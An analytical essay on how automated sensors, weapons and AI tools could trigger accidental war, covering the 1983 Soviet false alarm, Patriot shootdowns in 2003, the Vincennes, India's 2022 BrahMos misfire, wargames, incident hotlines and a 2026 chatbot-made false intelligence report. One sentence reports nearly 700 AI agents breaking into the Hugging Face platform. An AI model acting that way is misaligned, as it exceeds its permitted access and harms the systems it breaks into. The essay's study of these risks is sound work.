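A machine-learning detector would do the job of Oko's software, turning sensor data into a report for an officer. Developers could train it on some real launches, since American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, expects that they would have to rely largely on synthetic data, or simulated examples, for the rest of the training.

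In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained models only on simulated radar images of military vehicles and tested them on real ones. At first, the differences between the two kinds of image made it hard for the models to learn anything that carried over. By varying the simulated images and combining several models, the researchers raised accuracy above 95%. The gap can therefore shrink a great deal, but the researchers could measure this only because they had real images to test on. Developers of a nuclear attack detector have no real images of an attack.

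The 1983 reflection was also outside the conditions that Oko's designers had planned for. In machine learning this is called distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. Even a small shift can reduce accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) reports that existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on a new set of test photographs, although the procedure for collecting it closely followed the one behind the standard set. Saltini imagines a more dangerous case, set during a war over Taiwan in 2029. A detector with a perfect record on test launches reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles, possibly because a routine submarine drill has coincided with odd atmospheric conditions. The scenario is fictional, but test records do cover only the conditions that occurred during the tests.

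An officer could not rely on a confidence score to reveal the problem, because checking a model's calibration takes many cases with known answers, and there are no past attacks against which to check a score of 99%. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90% confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the image classifiers of the time were often far more confident than accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that newer designs were much better calibrated and that their calibration suffered less when the data shifted, so overconfidence is not a fixed property of neural networks.

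Such a score can mislead even if it is accurate on the test data, because it depends on how common attacks were in that data. If half the test examples show attacks, a signal that gets a 99% confidence score would mean only about a 0.01% probability of a real attack when the daily chance of one is one in a million, the figure used earlier.

Oko's false alarm was accidental, but an adversary might try to deceive its successor. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) reports that black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had full knowledge of the model, which an enemy might lack, and a road sign is much easier to alter than a missile plume. A nuclear state would also have more reason to hide an attack than to fake one, since a convincing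 fake invites retaliation, but a third party that wanted two other states to fight might have reason to fake one.

Petrov had helped to design and install his centre, but he still could not tell why it was reporting missiles, and the investigation took six months. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) also describes the difficulty of explaining a neural network's answers as a danger. This difficulty is a real drawback for the engineers who have to repair a system, but it would have made little difference on the night of the alarm.

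### Would an AI have reported an attack?

An AI in Petrov's seat would probably have reported an attack, as people often say, if it had received only the satellite's main image. Oko's own software reported one. A program that followed the written procedure would also have done so, because the satellite was working and the alert had the highest rating. But software could also have considered that there were only five launches, that the auxiliary channel showed nothing, and that the system was new and had a history of breakdowns. Using these clues doesn't require human intuition, but someone would have had to think of them in advance and give the program access to them.

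Petrov himself had not worked out that the alarm was false. He told TIME that he put the chance of a real attack at 50-50 and did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. With the evidence evenly balanced, he chose which mistake to risk. The designers of an automatic system have to make that choice beforehand. If p is the probability of an attack, M the harm done by dismissing a real one and F the harm done by reporting a false one, then reporting is the less harmful choice on average when

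p × M > (1 − p) × F

Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, so the decision depended on whether missing an attack would be worse than reporting a false one. Soviet procedure in effect treated a missed attack as the worse error, which made some sense if higher headquarters were going to check the report. Petrov thought a false report was worse. A program could have produced the same estimate as Petrov and still reported an attack, because its designers had weighed the two errors differently.

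The common claim therefore holds for a program that copied the procedure or received only the main image, but not for every program that engineers could have built. Testing a current language model on the 1983 situation would not settle the question, because its training data almost certainly includes the story.

According to PBS, the alignment that caused the reflection may have been the first of its kind since Oko became operational, so an AI model trained on the system's own records might never have encountered one. A better model could still have recognised the reflection by taking the sun's position into account, since that was predictable. Engineers who foresaw the problem could have simulated it, but they could also have written a simple rule to distrust signals from the direction of the sun.

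If the software discounts signals whenever the sun lines up with the missile fields, an enemy can calculate the best time to attack. The Soviet Union apparently dealt with this from 1984 by placing another satellite over the eastern Atlantic, so that at least one of the two viewing angles was always free of reflections. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out reflections. A model trained today could draw on decades of recorded reflections and would probably handle them well, but how it would handle an effect nobody has recorded matters more.

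Researchers could test that by removing every sun reflection from archived satellite data, training a model on the rest and showing it the reflections. They could repeat the test with each other known cause of false alarms. The defenders would have good evidence if the model marked the new signals as unfamiliar, and the critics would if it confidently reported missiles. The test would also need real launches recorded in poor conditions, to check that the model was not avoiding false alarms by missing missiles. Much of this data is secret, so only the armed forces that hold it could run the test properly.

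The rarest errors would be very hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a detector gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, its operators would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. Running several satellites at once would shorten the test only if the same sunlight and clouds did not affect them all.

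## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The officers who doubted the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had minutes to think, and the computers that misled them could not fire anything. Air-defence systems combine the sensor, the computer and the missiles, and leave operators much less time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A US Air Force F-16 also attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Patriot did not use machine learning. It recognised missiles using rules its programmers had written.

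### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches a screen. The battery's computer combines successive radar echoes from an object into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, height, speed and direction. It compares the track with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles, sends the object a radio signal requesting identification, and shows the result as a symbol on the screen.

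In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In automatic mode, Patriot is therefore an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

An engineer at Patriot's manufacturer told Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, that the automatic mode's logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because they expected it to be used only in a nuclear war, at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began to use it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people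 to control each step. According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war trusting automatic mode too much.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. A timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Engineers had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

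### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no orders to shoot at aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's profile for such a missile, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery.

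The match was possible because the profile was very broad. Programmers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have narrowed it to the known threat from Iraq.

The computer also took into account that the Tornado had not answered the battery's encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) query, known as Mode 4. In IFF, a radar station sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The equipment had passed a check before take-off, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

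Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the whole IFF set, loading the codes would not have helped, because both identification checks would have failed together in a common-cause failure.

Patriot's rules counted an object's failure to answer an identification query as evidence that it was a missile. Silence is much weaker evidence that an object is hostile than a valid reply is that an aircraft is friendly, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter doesn't reply either.

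The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. In this case, the battery's isolation gave it no protection and removed one way of catching the error.

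The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired at the Tornado, and the missile killed its pilot and navigator instantly. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British explanation is more useful, because equipment will sometimes fail in any large air force. The Tornado would probably have survived the same fault if the Patriot's threat profile had been narrower, its communications better or its firing rule slower.

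The crew had orders and training to accept the system's classification, and they accepted one that was wrong. Although the accident is often cited as an example of automation bias, controlled experiments are a better way to measure that tendency.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy air-defence radar and destroyed it with a missile, without hurting anyone. Pilots had come to fear Patriots because the radars often locked on to their aircraft. Ding quotes one pilot as saying after the attack, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

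The battery never fired at the F-16, but its radar lock-on, which warns a pilot that a missile may follow, was enough to provoke an attack. Between two hostile states, an automated radar could likewise provoke an attack by a pilot who had no orders to start a fight.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. According to Hawley, this precaution failed on 2 April, when the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

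The interceptor had its own seeker for the last part of its flight. In Hawley's account, the seeker searched for the reported missile, detected nothing there and homed in on a nearby Navy F/A-18. US military investigators, however, concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

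The two accounts may be compatible, depending on where the false track came from. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding cites Theodore Postol, one of the researchers who reconstructed the 1983 satellite alarm, who suggested that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the track of a ballistic missile. In that case, the F/A-18 would have helped to create the false track that led to it being shot down. Postol called his explanation an informed guess, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

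If Postol is right, the agreement between two batteries and a command centre was weak evidence that the track was real. Each additional radar could have made a false track more likely, and sharing the track would have put it on more screens.

People took part in both shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to think but no way to check the classification. The officer in the second case gave an order without understanding its effect, because he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

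### Rare errors in crowded airspace

Patriot performed very well against ballistic missiles, the threat the Army had sent it to counter. The Defense Science Board reports that batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

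Patriot's error rate was very low, but there were so many friendly flights that mistakes made up a large share of its engagements. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and the rate for each radar observation was lower still, because up to 62 batteries could each have observed the same aircraft many times. But there were only eleven engagements, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. (Ding's total of twelve includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.) If Patriot had made half as many errors, one engagement in ten would still have been wrong. Even a low error rate can likewise make a large share of nuclear alarms false, which makes them hard to trust.

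The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing more information between air-defence systems and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. Mode 4 had already performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

Hawley is less confident about operator control. He thinks people are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and then taking over in the minute when it is wrong. He also supports automatic operation against a large missile salvo, which could overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the nine Iraqi missiles were not a large salvo. More operator control would have suited the 2003 war, but it could be fatal in a war with hundreds of incoming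 missiles, and a crew may not know in advance which kind of attack it faces.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more Patriots during the war. Iraq also fired no more missiles for them to intercept, so there is no evidence from the war of what harm the restriction might have done.

Hawley classifies these shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, the inevitable failures of a complex, fast-moving system. Ding disagrees about most of them. He accepts that the false track was hard to foresee, but notes that testers had already found Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Developers had not corrected the problem, and the Army had not included it in training. The Tornado's loss fits Ding's view better. Several faults had to occur together that night, but engineers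 knew about the two most important, misclassification and unreliable IFF.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system connected its radar, computers and missiles. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The crew nevertheless reported the climbing airliner as a descending F-14 fighter.

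The first error was in identification, when an operator received a military IFF code and wrongly matched it to the airliner. He had aimed the query at the area around the airport, and the equipment did not automatically move it along with the aircraft. Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, thinks in his history *The Fog of War* that the code most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. Meanwhile the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide what to do about the aircraft.

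The investigation never fully explained why the crew said the airliner was descending. According to Cox, the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number, 4474, to an American jet that was descending towards a carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he received an accurate description of the jet instead of the airliner. Ding considers this possible but unproven, and mentions another explanation, that operators read the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude.

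If Cox is right, the software contributed to the error even though its data were correct, because it reused a number without alerting the crew. The display was also poorly suited to the task because it had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes themselves during combat. The engineer Matt Jaffe had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, but the manufacturer left it out. His managers had some reasonable objections, such as limited screen space. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy consider adding the indicator.

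Crowe judged that Rogers had acted reasonably, because the aircraft had left an airfield that the military also used, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. He did not think the report of a descent had decided the matter. The captain of another American ship, the USS Sides, had much of the same information and concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because his radar showed it climbing and it gave off no fighter radar signals. According to Cox, he did not pass on his conclusion because he assumed the more advanced Vincennes had better information.

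Patriot misclassified the Tornado, and the battery's crew believed the classification. The Vincennes crew had correct altitude data on their own radar but reported the opposite. Guarding against the first kind of error requires a person with the time and information to question the computer's output. A computer might have caught the second error, for example by sounding an alarm when a spoken report contradicted the radar. Requiring a person to make the decision to fire would not have saved either aircraft, because people made both decisions.

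The aftermath is also relevant to the risk of war. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists errors in Crowe's first public statements, including the claims that the airliner was diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Cox writes that Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate. British investigators of the Tornado shootdown had access to American witness statements and said they could not have established the facts so accurately without the US Army's help. Rivals would be much less likely to share such evidence, especially in the first hours.

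### Friendly fire since 2024

Shortly before 3 a.m. Red Sea time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. Both crew members ejected and survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the American ships. The cruiser had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

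The Navy's stated causes for the Gettysburg case differ from those of earlier automated misclassifications, although the cruiser also has Aegis. The Navy's summary, published by the naval news site Seawaves, lists too little joint training with the carrier group, a lack of forceful backup for decisions on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the 152-page investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Failed equipment may have contributed to the misidentification, but that doesn't mean an automated system chose the wrong target.

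In the 2026 war with Iran, three American F-15Es crashed over Kuwait on 2 March during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members ejected. The US military attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistook the aircraft for enemies and fired three missiles. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) reports that investigators were also examining whether ground-based systems were involved.

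*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that by September the Congressional Research Service counted all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. None of these findings attributes the losses to automation. If the Journal's account is correct, the losses are evidence that a pilot under pressure can make the same mistake three times within minutes with no automated classifier involved.

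### What Directive 3000.09 would have changed

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

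Under the 2023 edition, developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. They must show that it works as expected and that they have minimised the chance of attacks on unintended targets. If they later change the system, they must test it again. Operators need adequate training, displays they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

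The rules on displays and procedures address the F/A-18 accident most directly. The launch might not have happened if the screen had clearly warned the officer that readying a launcher would fire it. Realistic tests with several radars close together might also have revealed the false tracks, and better training could have prepared crews to question such tracks.

Testing would have done less to prevent the Tornado shootdown. Testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and exercises had exposed the weakness of Mode 4. But nobody had both the authority and the will to stop the Army from using the system until engineers had corrected these faults. The directive's senior review could provide such a person, but the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select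 people as targets. Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit this exemption when it defends a base. The exemption has a military reason, since such attacks leave no time to approve each shot, but it also removes the extra review from a class of weapons that has already shot down friendly aircraft.

The Tornado's broken IFF, the flight route that took no account of Patriot's position, and the communications equipment that had not arrived were all faults outside the weapon, so a directive about weapon design can do little about them.

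The requirement for human judgement is the hardest to assess, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have satisfied it. They looked at the screen, followed their rules and decided to fire. Air-defence units had long worked under a similar rule of "positive human control", and Hawley found that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The standard would exclude the decision made that night only if it specified what information the crew must have and how long they must have to use it.

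## India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan in 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which crossed the border and crashed in Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Neither government has reported that AI played any part, and no computer misidentified a target, unlike in the 2003 Patriot case. The accident is useful here because it shows how one nuclear-armed state reacted when another's missile landed on its territory by mistake.

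### Seven minutes of flight, two days of silence

The missile took off during an exercise that air force inspectors were auditing, according to Businessworld. Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, told reporters the next day that Pakistani radars had detected it at 6:43 p.m., while it was still over India. It came from the Sirsa area in northern India and at first seemed to be heading for an Indian firing range. It then turned towards Pakistan and came down at 6:50 near the town of Mian Channu, an estimated 124 km inside the country. Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* reports that it damaged some civilian property.

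The radars could not show why the missile had turned, and seven minutes left little time to ask India. India did not comment publicly until 11 March, a day after Pakistan announced the crash. Its defence ministry then called the launch "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The two countries' heads of military operations have a hotline, but Bloomberg reported that month that India had not used it to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's foreign ministry complained that India had failed to inform it immediately. A 2005 agreement requires each country to notify the other of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and India could not have given advance notice of an accidental launch.

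### An explanation that changed

In August 2022 the Indian Air Force announced that an inquiry had traced the launch to three officers who had not followed standard procedures. Kadidal (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports that all three lost their posts. More details emerged because one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court.

The air force told the court in March 2024 that the missile's "combat connectors" had remained attached to a junction box, according to Organiser's *IAF discloses factors behind accidental firing of BrahMos Missile* (2024). The convoy commander should have made sure that crews disconnected every missile on the launcher before it moved by road. An attached connector does not explain the launch by itself, though. The inquiry also found that the combat crew knew about the connectors and did not stop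 the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching", in a passage that Kazmi quotes in an article for a Pakistani research institute. The connectors apparently made a launch possible, and something the commander did set it off. (The vehicle is called a Mobile Autonomous Launcher, but "autonomous" here means that it carries its own power and fire-control equipment. It does not choose targets.)

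The inquiry heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. Its findings should be treated with some caution, because the air force disclosed them while defending the dismissals, and Sharma says it blamed him unfairly. The evidence favours an accident, although some Pakistani analysts, such as Hassan (2024) in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, doubt that it was one. India dismissed three officers, and its government told an Indian court that the launch had embarrassed the country and could have led to a "warlike situation", as The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports. But Pakistan had none of this evidence in March 2022. India said nothing for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction, an explanation it later replaced.

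### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss. Only one missile had arrived, it had not exploded or hit anything of military value, and the two countries were not in a crisis, all of which would have supported that assessment.

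Unlike a President who is about to lose several hundred missiles in their silos, Pakistan's leaders also had no need to decide before impact, because a single missile did not threaten their ability to retaliate later. Much of the reassuring evidence became available only after the missile landed. An unnamed Pakistani official told DW that the BrahMos was nuclear-capable, and a radar operator cannot tell an unarmed missile from an armed one.

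### The same accident with an autonomous weapon

A connector left in place affects one launcher, but faulty software may be running on every weapon of the same type, so the conditions that cause one to fire may cause others to fire too. One of Pakistan's best reasons for believing the launch was an accident was that only one missile had arrived, and such a common-cause failure would remove that reason.

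The accident would have been more dangerous in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's air bases for several days. A stray unarmed missile would then have looked like part of the fighting, and few Pakistani officers would have waited for India to explain it.

India knew quickly that it had fired a missile because a crew was with the launcher. A state whose autonomous weapon attacks far from any operator may learn of it from the enemy, and may then be unable to say what went wrong, as NORAD's engineers were after the 1979 alarm. A weapon's software can record its sensor data and decisions, though, and engineers could read such a log faster than an inquiry can question 16 witnesses. The state would still have to convince its adversary, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out how hard it is to signal that a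 software failure really was an accident. A state could make its claim more credible by switching off every weapon of the same type, but it would be least willing to do so in a crisis, when it might need them.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that Cold War proxy conflicts never became wars between the great powers partly because the two sides kept in contact and had hours to decide. They list India and Pakistan among today's high-risk pairs because rival great powers now back them, and they expect AI to shorten the time for decisions.

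### RAND's wargame

Two large autonomous forces have never faced each other in a crisis, so researchers have used games to explore what might happen. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button et al., 2020) describes a game the RAND Corporation ran about a future conflict in East Asia. China, the United States and America's allies all had large numbers of AI and uncrewed systems. Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had.

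The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published a summary of the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, but the attack had little effect. American and Japanese warships then held exercises with their missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China only watched. China then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, on the advice of its AI. The American players did not understand the purpose of this, and the blockade failed.

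China then turned to submarine attacks on shipping. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired a full-scale missile attack at their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

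RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves offers little evidence of this, because blockades and submarine campaigns are slow. Two other causes are easier to see. The American players could not interpret an action that a machine had recommended, and China may have thought that destroying uncrewed craft carried little risk because nobody would die, but the other side responded by killing a crew.

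In RAND's analysis, escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. There is some real-world evidence that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing people. The United States did not retaliate when Russian pilots forced an American MQ-9 drone into the Black Sea in 2023. But in the game, the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves, and a government that expected the same result might reject it.

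A single wargame can suggest what to study and show that a route to war is conceivable, but it can't show how likely that route is. RAND's game can't even show that the machines caused the escalation, because RAND did not have the same players fight the same crisis without them. The players also had to imagine how forces that neither country had deployed on a large scale would behave. Repeated games with randomly assigned conditions would be better evidence, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games from 2023 that used this design.

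### Rules for encounters between machines

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which their navies shared information and notified each other to prevent dangerous misunderstandings. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, proposes a similar "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would agree how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and set up military contacts for questions, possibly including a hotline. The paper also suggests marking these craft to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of some areas.

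Outsiders cannot inspect the software of a rival's drone, which makes most arms control on autonomy very hard to verify. But they can watch what the drone does, so they could check compliance with rules about its behaviour.

According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, existing rules fit uncrewed craft badly because some require a lookout on board and others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft. The article describes another wargame, by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution, in which the United States and China sent large uncrewed forces into a crisis in the South China Sea. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argues that this would be a small burden, since the United States would probably program its craft to behave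 that way anyway, and that predictable behaviour by even one side removes some of the confusion.

An agreement on autonomous systems would probably achieve only modest results. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents have continued. States also abandon rules that put them at a disadvantage, as they did in the First World War, when submarines could not stop merchant ships as the law required without exposing themselves to attack. Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS proposal, says the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict and that a version for autonomous systems would work best in peacetime.

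One of the proposed rules could make an accident worse. CNAS suggests that autonomous systems might hold fire unless fired upon, and that this could be stable if every state adopted the rule. But if one system fired by mistake, the other side's systems would shoot back, and the first side's remaining systems would then be under attack too. A rule for returning fire therefore needs a pause in which people can talk, at least where the first shot has done little damage.

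Rules for military encounters would not have prevented the BrahMos launch, because the missile was launched from Indian soil. A hotline would have been useful, but India and Pakistan already had one.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a channel specifically for AI accidents. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Later that week President Trump and President Xi met in Washington and agreed to create the channel and hold further AI talks by November, according to the White House announcement reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). However, the summit produced no formal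 AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The channel was still unfinished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries "are establishing" it. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had not announced a date for the November talks either.

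Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to handle civilian AI systems that break into computers or cause serious damage, for example by shutting down a hospital, so it may not be meant for weapons. The focus on civilian systems is reasonable after a group of nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. One expert, Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Another, Melanie Sisson, thought both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command.

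The BrahMos accident suggests that rules for using a hotline matter more than having one. India had a working hotline, knew it had fired a missile and had strong reasons to avoid a war, yet it let Pakistan announce the crash first. A government in that position delays because it wants to establish the facts and fears embarrassment. A rule could counter this by requiring a first call within minutes, before anyone knows the cause. The caller would say only that a weapon is out of control, that nobody ordered an attack and where the weapon is heading. The caller should not guess at the cause, because a wrong guess would make later explanations harder to believe.

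Trump and Xi went a little further when they met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying both agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The two countries had applied this idea to nuclear weapons in 2024, and the new agreement extends it to conventional forces. However, no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also would not cover an accident like India's, in which people were at the launcher and nobody had decided to start an operation.

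## The AI-assisted intelligence report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to a false intelligence report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. No sensor or weapon had failed, and people made every decision.

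### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

Ynetnews, which retells CNN's story in detail, says the report's author was an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees elite units such as the Navy SEALs. The analyst had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly linked the cargo to nuclear weapons. Such plausible but false output is called a hallucination.

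The word covers several mistakes, and the public accounts do not say which one the chatbot made. It may have invented a fact, combined records about two different shipments, or read too much into a vague entry on the manifest. A person could also have made the last mistake, because many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses.

The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Commanders began to prepare an interception. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and others confirmed that American aircraft were already in the air.

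Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Perfil adds that they checked the original data and found inconsistencies, and the military then called off the operation.

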